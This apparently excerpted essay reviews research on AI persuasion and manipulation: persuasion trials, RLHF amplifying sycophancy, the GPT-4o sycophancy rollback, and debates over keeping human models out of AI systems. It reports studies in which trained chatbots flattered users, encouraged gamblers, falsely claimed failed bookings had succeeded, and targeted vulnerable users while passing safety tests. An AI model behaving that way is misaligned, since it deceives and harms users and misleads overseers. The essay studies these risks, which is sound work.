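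The number of factual claims fits this explanation. The unrestricted AI made about 37 claims per conversation and the slowed one about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims predicted almost all the differences in average persuasiveness. People rated the slowed AI much lower than the unrestricted one for the strength of its arguments and for how much they had learned. The gap was only about half as large when they rated how well the AI understood them.

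Listening seems to have helped the human persuaders little. In 71% of their conversations, they reported relying more on stories, the other person's values, or open questions and attentive listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than those in which they relied mainly on facts. However, the persuaders chose their own approach and may have turned to listening when facts weren't working.

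These results don't show how much it helps to see a person's reactions, because every persuader in the study could see them. They also don't show that human experts would lose in person, where a canvasser on the doorstep can see a face, hear a voice and speak much faster than he types.

People in the fourth experiment made a more consequential choice, deciding how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. They first talked to an AI or to a canvasser who had worked for a firm that raised money for the charity. Compared with a chat about something else, the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

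### A chatbot that reads heart rate and pupils

Some psychics watch the sitter's breathing and pupils, which a text conversation doesn't convey. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) gave a chatbot similar information. Twenty-four people wore a virtual-reality headset that measured heart rate and pupil size, and each had four spoken conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against an opinion they held. In two of the four, the software sent the model a summary of these signals after every reply. Participants learned about this only halfway through.

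Before the disclosure, people rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 when it received the signals and 2.33 when it did not. Across all conversations, opinions moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 with the signals and 12 of 46 without them. After the disclosure, the difference in ratings shrank to 0.33 points and was no longer significant. Opinion change did not clearly drop. The disclosure always came before the second half of the session, so tiredness or practice might explain the change in ratings equally well.

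The signals may not have caused the original difference either. When the model received them, it was also instructed to infer the person's state, choose a tone and adapt. Wei and colleagues removed both the signals and these instructions in the other conversations. The model used a question mark in 68% of its replies with the signals, compared with 92% without them. Perhaps people found a chatbot more convincing when it made statements.

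In an earlier test, human judges noticed replies adapted to the person's emotion in 99.6% of cases when the model had both the signals and an instruction to use them, compared with 15.1% with the instruction alone and 2.8% with the signals alone. The signals changed what the model wrote when it was told to use them, but the test doesn't show that the model read anyone's feelings correctly.

A version of the replay would test whether the information in the signals matters. The model would always get the same instructions, but in half the conversations the heart rate and pupil data would come from someone else's session. If the model were just as persuasive with the other person's data, the signals would have worked only as a prompt to sound confident and perceptive.

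### What changes of opinion leave open

Opinion trials measure how much people's views change, but whether people were manipulated depends on how they were influenced. Good reasons and false ones can produce the same ten-point shift.

Most claims in the 2025 trials by Hackenburg and colleagues were accurate, with 81% rated so by an AI system with web search. Accuracy fell in some of the most persuasive set-ups. When one version of GPT-4o was told to argue with information, 62% of its claims were accurate, against 78% under other instructions. But the false claims don't seem to be why people were persuaded. When the researchers told a large open-source model to make up information, it made more false claims and was no more persuasive.

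In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relation between how many inaccurate claims a persuader made and how strongly people felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. A persuader that learns only from people's reactions therefore gets hardly any signal that its claims are false, just as a sincere psychic gets little sign that the cards are irrelevant.

MindGames comes closer to manipulation, because a persuader can win against the rational program only by leaving out facts that would change its choice. The software in the original version of the game blocked false statements, so omission was the only way to mislead. Targets in the role-playing experiment seldom ended up with the best proposal. They could earn a dollar for each game in which they chose it, but their average bonus was nine cents. Many persuaders who won against people disclosed facts freely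 and relied on something else, however, so a win does not show that the persuader set out to mislead.

The stakes were also low, and most of the influence faded. Five to ten months after the 2026 conversations about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among those who answered again, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. No effect on new donations was detectable after about four and a half months. A fraudster who keeps up contact can renew a belief before it fades, and the week-long experiment with an AI partner on WhatsApp tested such ongoing contact better than these trials did. Opinions may also be a poor guide to actions. Earlier work that Hackenburg and colleagues cite found that an AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour can be unrelated, and that information-heavy conversations are less effective at getting people to take political action.

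Average effects can also hide the variation between people that would matter most to a manipulator. Suppose that personalisation adds 0.43 points on average. That could mean 0.43 points for everyone, or 43 points for one person in a hundred and nothing for the rest. A political campaign would gain about as much from either, but a fraudster who needs only a few victims would much prefer the second. Neither he nor the people trying to stop him could tell from the average which one is true.

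## AI systems trained on users' reactions

A chatbot can also learn from people's reactions during training, before a conversation starts. The company collects replies that people liked and disliked, then adjusts the model's weights so that it is more likely to produce replies similar to the ones people liked. A single rating changes very little, but after many rounds the model has habits that win approval, and it uses them with people who have never rated anything.

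The click program did something similar with a fixed list of messages. A chatbot writes a new reply each time, so training changes how it tends to reply, even to messages nobody has sent before.

### How a slight preference becomes a strong habit

Sycophancy is the tendency to affirm what a user believes or wants to hear, even when it is wrong. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training on approval increases it. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers usually train a second program, the reward model, to predict which of two replies people will prefer. They then train the chatbot to score well with the reward model, with a penalty for straying too far from its original behaviour. The chatbot that does best under these rules gives each reply with a probability proportional to:

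original probability × e^(β × reward)

Here β measures how strongly the training favors reward. Suppose that a chatbot agrees with a false belief 30% of the time, and that raters prefer the agreeing reply to the correction in 60% of comparisons. In the most common kind of reward model, this gives agreement a reward 0.405 higher than correction. With the same rater preferences, the chatbot ends up agreeing 39% of the time if β is 1 and 76% of the time if β is 5. Because this kind of training amplifies habits the model already has, a chatbot that originally agreed only 1% of the time would reach about 7% even if β is 5, and one that never agreed would not start.

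If raters prefer corrections, the same formula makes the chatbot less sycophantic. Shapira and colleagues found in their experiments that reward models often favoured agreement, and that this changed the chatbot's behaviour in every configuration they considered.

### Training on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, examined what happens when chatbots are trained on ratings from users instead of paid raters. A chatbot usually knows nothing about the paid rater who will judge its reply, so it can learn only what pleases raters on average, but users reveal something about themselves in their messages.

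The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already gone through safety training. Experimenting on real people would have been expensive and ethically doubtful, so another language model played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The software treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained the chatbot on both, and repeated the process with new conversations.

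| Setting | What earned high ratings | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Users talk about a harmful habit, such as gambling or theft, as if to a therapist | Supporting the habit | To encourage it, sometimes with practical advice |
| Users want to book a trip, table or event, but the booking tool fails | Not mentioning the failure | To claim that the booking had worked, or to talk the user out of it |
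| Users ask whether to try something risky, such as smoking | The user trying it, because the simulated users then had a good experience | To leave out the drawbacks |
| Users ask about politics | Agreement | To agree strongly, however extreme the view |

In one conversation, a simulated pharmacist with a gambling problem was thinking of selling medicine from her pharmacy. The trained chatbot praised the plan and advised her on how to hide it.

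The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. Williams and colleagues also found it in Gemma 2, another family of models, including a 27-billion-parameter version. Each conversation had only one or two exchanges, so the chatbot needed little more than the reaction to its latest reply to learn, as in model-free learning. Training on conversations of up to ten turns was unstable and did not make the chatbot noticeably more harmful.

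Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour and acknowledge that parts of the set-up are unrealistic. The experiment shows what a chatbot learns from such users, but not how many real users are like them.

### Finding the vulnerable users

In the therapy setting, Williams and colleagues then made only some users vulnerable, meaning that those users would reward harmful encouragement, while the others rated sound advice more highly. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to encourage those users' harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

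In this experiment the chatbot had notes on each user, as a hot reader would. The notes described vulnerable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. In follow-up experiments, where half the users were vulnerable, the researchers replaced these descriptions with other clues or removed them.

| What distinguished vulnerable users | What happened |
|---|---|
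| Fairly clear hints in the user's own message | The chatbot learned to target them faster than it had with the notes |
| Faint hints in the message | It struggled with one exchange but succeeded with two |
| Nothing at the start, because both groups opened identically | It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% with the others |
| Only a favourite colour in the notes, red or blue | It learned to target them faster than it had with the descriptions of character |

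A simple calculation shows why clues matter so much. Suppose encouraging a vulnerable user raises the chatbot's ratings by G compared with honest advice, and encouraging anyone else lowers them by C. If a user is vulnerable with probability p, encouragement raises ratings on average when p exceeds C ÷ (G + C). Herley's fraudster uses the same threshold to decide whether to pursue a group of people. If G and C are equal, the chatbot gains only by encouraging users who are more likely than not to be vulnerable. When 2% of users are vulnerable and there are no clues, no user meets that condition. A reliable clue puts the vulnerable users above the threshold and leaves everyone else below it.

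In the experiment with identical openings, about 79% of the harmful conversations were with vulnerable users. If only 2% of users had been vulnerable and the chatbot had made errors at the same rates, that share would have been 7%, and bad ratings would probably have pushed the chatbot back towards honest advice. The follow-up experiments therefore don't show that a chatbot could identify such a small minority from conversation alone.

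### Safety training and AI judges

Williams and colleagues tried two ways to prevent the harmful behaviour. One was to mix standard safety examples into each round of training. This did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting, even when these examples made up 75% of the data. But it improved the chatbot's scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxic language, so those tests would have falsely reassured a developer who relied on them. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained chatbot scored no differently from the original on these tests, even without the safety examples.

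The other approach used a second AI model, GPT-4o-mini, to filter out harmful conversations before the chatbot learned from them. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked best in every setting. In the therapy and political settings, the filter removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the chatbot still became harmful by learning from borderline ones. In the booking setting, the chatbot stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and instead nudged users to give up, which was harder for the filter to recognise as harmful.

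### When the chatbot cannot tell users apart

In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a chatbot, the small model Qwen2.5-7B, on simulated users whose goals it could not see. The researchers varied the share of users who wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong, from none to half.

They then tested the chatbot on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether the writer was at fault. Before training, the chatbot sided with 34% of the writers voted at fault and 61% of the others. For every ten-point increase in the percentage of validation-seeking users in training, it sided with another 3% to 4% of the writers at fault. When training included no such users, it still sided with about 34% of them.

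After training, the chatbot distinguished the two groups of writers as well as before, but it sided with both more often. Asking for honesty made little difference. The chatbot's rate of agreement with writers at fault rose by 11 percentage points when they asked to be told if they were wrong, and by 13 points when they didn't.

When the researchers let the chatbot see each user's goal during training, it learned to favor users who said they wanted validation. It sided with at least 96% of them, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with at-fault users who had other goals.

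The two studies are consistent if the outcome depends on how much the chatbot can tell about its users. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, a user's opening message predicted the hidden goal with only 63% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The chatbot also seldom tried disagreeing, so it had little chance to learn that some users would have preferred it. In terms of the threshold, C seemed close to zero, so agreeing with everyone was the better strategy. A psychic who can't tell sitters apart has a similar reason to give them all the same flattering reading.

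### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then used in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version flattered users and also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing it on Friday 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

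The GPT‑4o update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought the ratings had probably made the sycophancy worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account published a few days earlier, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

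This is OpenAI's explanation of its own mistake, and it does not separate the effect of the ratings from the effects of the other changes. But it fits the experimental results, and the company had little reason to invent a flaw in its training method.

OpenAI's tests before the release also relied on users' reactions. It gave the new version to a small number of users, who liked it, judging by their ratings, their choices between replies and how much they used it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead. Testing whether users approve of a model can't show that it has learned to win approval in the wrong way. Similarly, when Hyman was a young palm reader, his clients' satisfaction convinced him that palmistry worked.

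GPT-4o was not the only sycophantic model. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 50% more than people did, including when users mentioned deceiving or manipulating someone.

### What real people reward

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked at users' ratings of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. They used AI to flag conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's value judgements or lead the user to act against those values. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, a risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand of 1.5 million conversations.

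In a separate set of more than 500,000 rated interactions, users gave a thumbs-up to flagged conversations more often than to conversations in general, including when they seemed to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average when users had acted on the chatbot's words or judgements in ways they often regretted. Users can rate down a harm only if they notice it, and someone who has accepted a false belief usually hasn't noticed it. The study can't show what these users would have thought of a different reply, and people who leave ratings may differ from those who don't.

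Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They used it to choose the best of up to 32 replies to each of 360 prompts designed to tempt a chatbot into harmful replies. The chosen replies were harmful about as often as unselected ones. So the reward model neither favoured harmful replies, as users apparently did, nor selected against them.

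Raters' preferences also vary between groups. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three collections of human judgements used to study or train chatbots. In two of them, people preferred the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one, by margins of 10.6 and 8.6 percentage points. In the third, whose raters were recruited in five countries to capture diverse values, the margin was 1.5 points. The collections differed more when a user made a false claim about a moral or personal matter. In those cases, voters on Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing models, favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while the raters in five countries slightly preferred the less agreeable one.

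Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that a general human taste for flattery is too simple an explanation of sycophancy. That seems right, but strong enough training can turn even a small average preference into a large effect, as in the example of the raters who prefer agreement 60% of the time.

### Has the chatbot acquired a model of its users?

A chatbot trained on ratings has at least an implicit general model of people. Williams and colleagues found that habits learned on one kind of problem carried over to others, and often to quite different settings. The click program's tally could not carry over in this way. But much of the chatbot's general knowledge came from the text it had learned from earlier, and the ratings mainly changed how the chatbot used it.

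There is also evidence that the chatbot models individual users. In the experiment with identical openings, it could tell the groups apart only by how each user answered, as a cold reader does, and it did so with some success. In the political setting, it also inferred opinions from ordinary text. For example, a user might worry that children spend too much time on screens and ask what the chatbot thought, and the chatbot worked out which answer the user hoped for. It could do this before training on ratings, when it was already quite sycophantic in this setting. The ability is also modest, since the user's question makes the hoped-for answer fairly obvious.

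The favourite-colour experiment shows that such targeting can require little understanding. Liking red doesn't make a person gullible. The chatbot learned only that encouragement earned high ratings from people who liked red, much as Clever Hans learned to stop tapping when a head moved. This is associative theory of mind at most. In a single similar run, Zhang and colleagues gave each kind of user a meaningless label, and the chatbot did not learn to target anyone. They caution that this run ended up with an unusual pattern of rewards, so the two results may not conflict.

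Williams and colleagues also had a trained chatbot write out its reasoning before replying. The reasoning differed between vulnerable and other versions of the same user, and in it the chatbot nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. A model's written reasoning need not reflect what produces its reply, so these passages can't be taken as a manipulator's private thoughts about a victim. Williams and colleagues suspect that the training had distorted the reasoning into an excuse.

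A more direct method is to train a probe, which is a simple program that tries to predict a fact about the user from the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a message. If a probe predicted which users were vulnerable more accurately after the model was trained on ratings than before, that training would have strengthened the model's representation of vulnerability. Researchers would then need to alter those activations and check whether the advice changed, since a model can contain information that it doesn't use. If both tests succeeded, researchers could read the model's implicit picture of the user from its activations.

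Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models and found that putting a profile of the user directly before the question increased inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. Including earlier conversations also increased it, even when they came from a different person. So part of the effect comes from including any personal material, not from information about the particular user.

### Chatbots compared with psychics

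*The LLMentalist Effect*, a 2023 essay by the software engineer and web designer Baldur Bjarnason, argues that chatbots convince people the same way psychics do. In *LLMs aren't very bright. Why are so many people fooled?*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the comparison "both damning and correct".

In Bjarnason's account, people who are already enthusiastic about AI are the most likely to keep talking to a chatbot. Publicity leads them to expect intelligence, and warnings that the technology is at an early stage give them an excuse for its mistakes, like a psychic's remark that messages may come through imperfectly. The replies seem specific but are statistically generic, and the user makes them fit. He thinks training on ratings makes this worse, because raters with little time or expertise reward whatever sounds right, which favours Barnum statements and other psychics' techniques.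 He believes developers did this by accident and fooled themselves too, like psychics who believe in their own powers.

The essay makes claims about users' impressions and about the models' abilities, and later research partly supports the first. In an experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then chose one to continue with. More than half (54.6%) chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who did were more likely than the others to say that their choice had understood them best, but no more likely to say that it had given the most useful advice.

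People also seem to dislike being corrected. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants rated an objective chatbot 3.66 out of 5 for respect and a strongly sycophantic one 4.47. The unmodified chatbot's score did not differ significantly from those of the sycophantic versions, perhaps because it was already agreeable enough.

There is less support for the idea that ratings teach chatbots to make Barnum statements. Those fit nearly everyone, whereas a sycophantic reply endorses what one user has just said. If the replies in the study by Zhang and colleagues had been generic, the chatbot would have sided equally often with writers who were at fault and writers who were not. Before the training, it sided with 34% of those at fault and 61% of the others, and the gap remained afterwards. Training on approval produces behavior closer to Hyman's golden rule of telling people what they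 want to hear.

Users' impressions can't show whether language models have real abilities, just as a sitter's enthusiasm can't show that a medium has powers. A test of those abilities has to exclude such impressions, as O'Keeffe and Wiseman's blind test of mediums did. Language models often do very well in such tests. In MindGames, the rational program could not be flattered and did not read meaning into vague remarks, yet o3 beat the human persuaders against it when o3 could see the program's information and preferences. Models in 2026 also solve mathematical problems whose answers others can check, and write programs that run.

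Bjarnason's argument was weak even in 2023, because it inferred what the models can't do from how they work. A reply can be a statistically likely continuation of a question and also the right answer. He was justified in distrusting users' reports, though, and a chatbot can be both able and sycophantic, so that its good answers lend credibility to its bad ones, like the safe statements in the reports that Meehl criticised. A chatbot that has correctly fixed someone's spreadsheet may seem more trustworthy when it tells them they were right to quarrel with their sister.

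## Would an AI without models of humans still be able to manipulate people?

All these chatbots were trained on human writing before anyone rated their replies, so they can't show how a system with almost no information about people would behave. Some AI safety researchers would like to build such systems.

Kumar and Garrabrant, who worked at DeepMind and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the case in 2019 in *Thoughts on Human Models*. They were writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can. By "human models" they meant any learned model of human preferences, approval, thinking or behaviour. Their argument about manipulation runs as follows:

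1. Manipulating people is much easier with a good psychological model of them, because the model helps to predict what mistakes they will make, what they will overlook and how they will respond.
2. A system that models people accurately is close in design to one that uses its model to manipulate them, so a bug or a misunderstanding by the builders could turn one into the other.
3. Leaving human models out therefore lowers the risk of manipulation.

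*HumanLLM* (2026) is a recent example of how closely modelling people can be related to manipulating them. It trains language models to imitate human thinking, including deference to authority and the urge to return favours, for use in role play and social research. It advises against using these models for automated negotiation or political messaging. This warning is not a measurement, but it is more credible because the developers have an interest in seeing their models used.

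Kumar and Garrabrant also argue that models of humans make a system's work harder to check. In their example, an AI designs a mass transit system, and people first test the AI on invented cities. Suppose half of its designs are good, and reviewers approve 90% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. Then 82% of the approved designs are good. Suppose another system is no better at engineering but can make a bad design as convincing as a good one. Reviewers then approve 90% of all its designs, and only half of the approved designs are good.

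Kumar and Garrabrant concede that leaving out human models doesn't remove the risk of manipulation. When reviewers find a flaw, the builders change the system and try again. Over many rounds, this process drifts towards outputs that fool the reviewers, even if no version of the system models them. Kumar and Garrabrant think this drift is weaker than the pressure inside a system that searches for whatever people will approve.

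If the builders try 20 versions of a design and keep the one that reviewers like best, their choice carries at most 4.3 bits of information about the reviewers (the base-2 logarithm of 20). A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A system with a good model of the reviewers can test thousands of drafts against that model before anyone sees a design.

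### The objection from cold reading

A system that can see how people react may learn what works on them without a psychological model, as Clever Hans did. It may also follow a script without knowing why the script works, as a telephone fraudster may. Leaving out human models would then remove only one way of manipulating people.

An AI that is restricted in how it models minds could still learn which outputs bring which responses from its users. *Behaviorist genie*, an older proposal on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, describes an AI that understands materials and machines but can model minds only in a few approved ways. The proposal lists the manipulation of users among the problems that this restriction might reduce. Its name refers to psychologists such as B. F. Skinner, who avoided talking about inner mental states. But Skinner trained pigeons very effectively by rewarding the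 behaviour he wanted, without any theory of what a pigeon believed.

Kumar and Garrabrant claim only that a psychological model makes manipulation much easier, so showing that someone can manipulate people without one doesn't contradict them. Without a model, a manipulator may need more attempts than real targets will allow.

The influencer also needs a source for its first moves. Suppose there are a million possible messages and only one would get an official to sign a form. A system that tries 1,000 different messages at random has one chance in a thousand of finding it. A system that starts with a list of 100 old sales tricks that includes the right one needs at most 100 tries. Partial reactions, such as hesitation, would shorten the random search, but only if some of the early messages come close enough to produce them.

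Psychics and con artists inherit such lists from books and playbooks, but a system with no exposure to people would start without one.

This last reply is weaker for a system that reasons well. Garrabrant has said that thinking about agents in general is already dangerous, though less so than thinking about humans. Suppose a system models its reviewer only as something that accepts or rejects plans based on their contents. Without any knowledge of psychology, it could still work out that leaving out an unwelcome figure might help get a plan accepted.

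### A thousand verdicts on transit plans

We can use the transit example to estimate roughly how much a system could learn from reactions alone. Suppose a company trains an AI only on engineering data, such as geometry, the strength of materials and simulated traffic. In each round the system proposes a plan in a fixed format, with a map, a timetable and a cost estimate. Officials accept or reject the plan, and the system gets only their verdict.

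A verdict has two possible values, so it carries at most one bit. A thousand rounds therefore carry at most 1,000 bits, the size of about 125 characters of ordinary computer text, and less if the officials are predictable. The table compares this with richer kinds of feedback, using Claude Shannon's rough estimate that written English carries about one bit per letter.

| What the officials send back | Most information it can carry |
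|---|---|
| 1,000 verdicts, half of them acceptances | 1,000 bits |
| 1,000 verdicts, one in ten an acceptance | 469 bits |
| 1,000 scores from 1 to 10 | 3,322 bits |
| 1,000 comments of 100 words | about 600,000 bits |
| 1,000 verdicts from each of 1,000 officials | 1,000,000 bits |

How much the system can learn from 1,000 bits depends on what it already knows. Ten yes-or-no answers can pick out one possibility from 1,024 if someone can list the possibilities and think of questions that halve the list each time. An experienced lobbyist with a mental list of types of official might need only a few well-chosen proposals to find out which type she was dealing with. The engineering system has no such list, so it can connect a verdict only with features of the plan, such as the number of stations or the length of the section on costs.

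Suppose the system varies 50 features independently, so that each appears in about half of the 1,000 plans. If officials accept about half of all plans, the system has an 80% chance of detecting a feature that changes the acceptance rate by nine percentage points. With the usual 5% significance test, it will also mistake two or three irrelevant features for ones that matter.

One of the 50 features might be a paragraph on the risk of cost overruns. If officials accept 40% of the plans that include it and 60% of those that don't, about 95 plans of each kind are enough to show the difference, and the system learns to leave the paragraph out. It doesn't represent officials, budgets or embarrassment, but the officials now approve plans they would have rejected if they had known the risk. If manipulation depends on how the influence works and not on what the influencer understood, the system has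 manipulated them. It has gained only a list of what officials accept, which is a very thin general model of people.

What the system learned would not carry over to other situations. It could not talk an engineer into giving it a password, because no transit plan is a step towards that and no verdict would reward such a step. Letting it send free-form messages would not help much. Its first attempts would be gibberish and the engineer would reject all of them, so it would learn nothing from the verdicts.

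Comments matter more than the number of bits suggests, because officials can state in them what a verdict only hints at, for instance that the mayor has promised the football club a station. At first, the engineering system could not read such a comment. It could learn that certain strings of letters tend to accompany rejections, but 1,000 short comments are far too few to learn a language from. Developers who wanted it to use comments would probably train it on ordinary text first, which would give it the general model of people that they had meant to leave out.

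Learning from many officials would help the system even if they sent only verdicts. With a million verdicts, it could reliably detect a change in the acceptance rate as small as about 0.3 percentage points, down from nine. If each verdict were labelled with the official who gave it, the system could also learn that a particular official accepts anything with a tunnel, which would be a very simple model of that individual.

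### Shah's counterargument

In a 2021 discussion with Garrabrant, Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, agreed that a system that models people is closer to manipulating them. His main objection to avoiding human models was that a system can't easily stay ignorant of people while they oversee it. When people check its reasoning, approving some steps and rejecting others, it learns about them to get their approval. Shah thought this oversight could make AI much safer, so giving it up to keep the system ignorant of people would be a bad trade.

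If overseers judge only results, such as whether a bridge design holds, their feedback may contain little information about people. Feedback on reasoning contains more, as Shah came to accept during the conversation. He guessed that feedback on reasoning might multiply the information about people in a physics system by ten, a figure he said he had made up. In a system that does sales or marketing, which has to know about people anyway, he guessed it might add only about 1%. So he thinks the task matters more than the source of the feedback, and he would favour using AI for physics and engineering over sales and marketing.

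Garrabrant's reasons had changed since 2019. He now emphasised that overseers could more easily distinguish thinking about physics from thinking about people than honest thinking about people from manipulative thinking. If a system should not be thinking about people, any sign that it is doing so is a warning. He admitted that with this approach, a system that learned to reason without human guidance might reason in ways nobody could follow. He wanted researchers to work on both this approach and the one with human oversight. Shah guessed that the latter was more than a hundred times as likely to succeed.

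In the transit example, the officials oversee the system through their verdicts, which keep the city from building a bad line but also teach the system to drop the paragraph on overruns. A verdict gives the system at most one bit of information, while a comment can give it hundreds, so overseers don't face a simple choice between supervising a system and keeping it ignorant.

The system also gets information about people from the task itself, since planning a transit network requires data on where they live, when they travel and how far they will walk. Districts that already have good service may be the ones with political influence. These facts would help little in persuading an official, but they mean that the 1,000 bits are an upper limit only on what the system learns about people from the verdicts.

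Shah also expects ignorance of people to give less protection as systems become more capable. A system slightly smarter than people might fail to trick them because it had never learned about them. A far smarter system with goals of its own would have a reason to learn about the outside world, including people, and might learn quickly. Garrabrant agreed that nobody should rely forever on an AI's lack of human models.

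In *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans* (2021), Paul Christiano considers a related idea, that a system which can't predict what people would say might answer questions honestly instead. He objects that keeping a fixed set of facts from an increasingly sophisticated system is "security through obscurity", and that training a system to answer people's questions may already reveal how they see the world.

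### Keeping people out of the training data

When Kumar and Garrabrant wrote, it was unclear whether developers could remove one subject from a model's knowledge without ruining the rest. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried this with medicine by filtering the text from which language models learn. Deleting individual tokens (words or parts of words) worked better than deleting whole documents and did less damage to other abilities. Their largest model was as weak at medicine as one taught the subject with about 7,000 times less computing power. Filtering had a greater effect on larger models, which partly answers the worry that more capable systems will work around gaps in their knowledge.

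Knowledge of people would be much harder to filter out than medical knowledge, which has its own vocabulary. Evidence of what people want and fear appears in novels, news reports, emails and the arguments under a programming question. Token filtering is better suited to this than deleting whole documents, because it can remove a passage and keep the rest of the page. But a filter thorough enough to remove this evidence from ordinary text might leave little besides equations and data tables.

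Noema's *Here’s How To Stop AI From Manipulating Us* makes a narrower proposal, that lawmakers prohibit developers from training AI on research in behavioural economics and neuroscience. The proposed ban would cover work on framing effects, where the presentation of a choice changes what people choose, and on herd behaviour, loss aversion and similar weaknesses. This would probably achieve little by itself. Maurer's con men exploited herd behaviour by filling a fake betting shop with accomplices, a trick they did not learn from economists, and a language model could learn it from a crime novel.

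It is also unclear which stage of training teaches a model to reason about minds. According to *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025), the ability might come from the original training text, or it might require later training on instructions or human feedback. In one earlier study, only the models with this later training beat children on theory-of-mind tasks. If later training creates the ability, filtering the original text would not be enough to prevent it. But later training may only teach models to show an ability they already had.

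Researchers could test the proposal more directly by repeating Williams and colleagues' simulated-user experiment with two chatbots, one of them trained on text with most of the psychology and personal conversation removed. Both would then train on the same ratings. If the chatbot trained on filtered text took many more rounds to start encouraging gamblers, its ignorance would have made it somewhat safer, and the number of extra rounds would indicate how much.

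Another way to separate an AI from people is to control the language it uses. *The case for training frontier AIs on Sumerian-only corpus* (early 2024) suggests training a scientific AI on research translated into Sumerian, a language that has been extinct for thousands of years and that probably fewer than 1,000 experts understand well. A less capable program would translate the AI's output into English only if it concerned medical research. To trick the operators, the AI would first have to trick the translator. If it escaped, it would have trouble deceiving anyone online, and any Sumerian found outside work on ancient history would look suspicious.

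The Sumerian proposal limits what the AI can send to people more than what it knows about them, since medical research in Sumerian is still about human beings. One commenter pointed out that the AI could pursue a hidden goal through its medical instructions. Another objected that a system with superhuman skill in physics and planning would be dangerous even if it never learned a human language. The proposal describes the language restriction as one layer of protection among several, and suggests Latin or an invented language if there is too little Sumerian to train on.

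Much other research aims to teach AI more about people. For example, *Mind2Dialogue* (2026) describes how to train chatbots on conversations with simulated users so that they get better at using personal context and reasoning about what others know. Developers have good commercial reasons to want this, because a chatbot that misjudges what its user knows is a poor assistant.

### What to limit besides the training data

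A designer who succeeded in keeping people out of the training data would still have to limit what the system learned from their reactions.

The number of rounds matters most when many people use the same system. A thousand verdicts from one city's officials might take years to collect, but a popular product could gather and pool a thousand from its users in minutes. The limit should therefore cover all copies and versions together. Developers might also want to save the officials' time by training a program to predict their verdicts, as they do with the reward models used to train chatbots. If the program learned only from the 1,000 verdicts, it could not contain more information about the officials than those verdicts do. But if it started as a language model, it would already contain a general model of people, and the transit system could practise against that any number of times.

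The amount of information in the officials' reactions is harder to limit, because some of it is unintended. If the system can see how long the officials took to decide, it learns which plans made them hesitate. Allowing only a bare verdict also loses useful feedback, since an official who rejects a plan because a bridge is unsafe can't tell the system why. Software that tests the bridge could give detailed feedback about engineering without revealing much about people. Kumar and Garrabrant similarly suggest that some existing safety methods might still work if an algorithm replaced the human source of feedback.

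Designers would also have to limit selection based on people's approval, because such selection can mislead people even when the system learns nothing. Suppose a system produces 1,000 draft plans, of which five are good and ten have a serious flaw that happens not to show. Officials who choose at random among the 15 that look good will pick a flawed one two times in three, even though nothing in the system aimed at this result. If the builders keep whichever version of the system produced the most popular plans, they add to the drift that Kumar and Garrabrant described.

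Scientist AI, a system proposed by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, would form hypotheses from a broad understanding of the world instead of trying to please people (TIME, 2025). It would not have to be ignorant of humans and might know a great deal about their weaknesses, so its safety would depend on training having removed any tendency to exploit them.

For the transit plans, the city could have some engineers examine the designs without sharing their findings with the system or its builders. Their judgement would stay independent because nothing had adapted to it. But if they found that the plans hid overruns and the builders used that finding to fix the system, the city would need new engineers for the next check.
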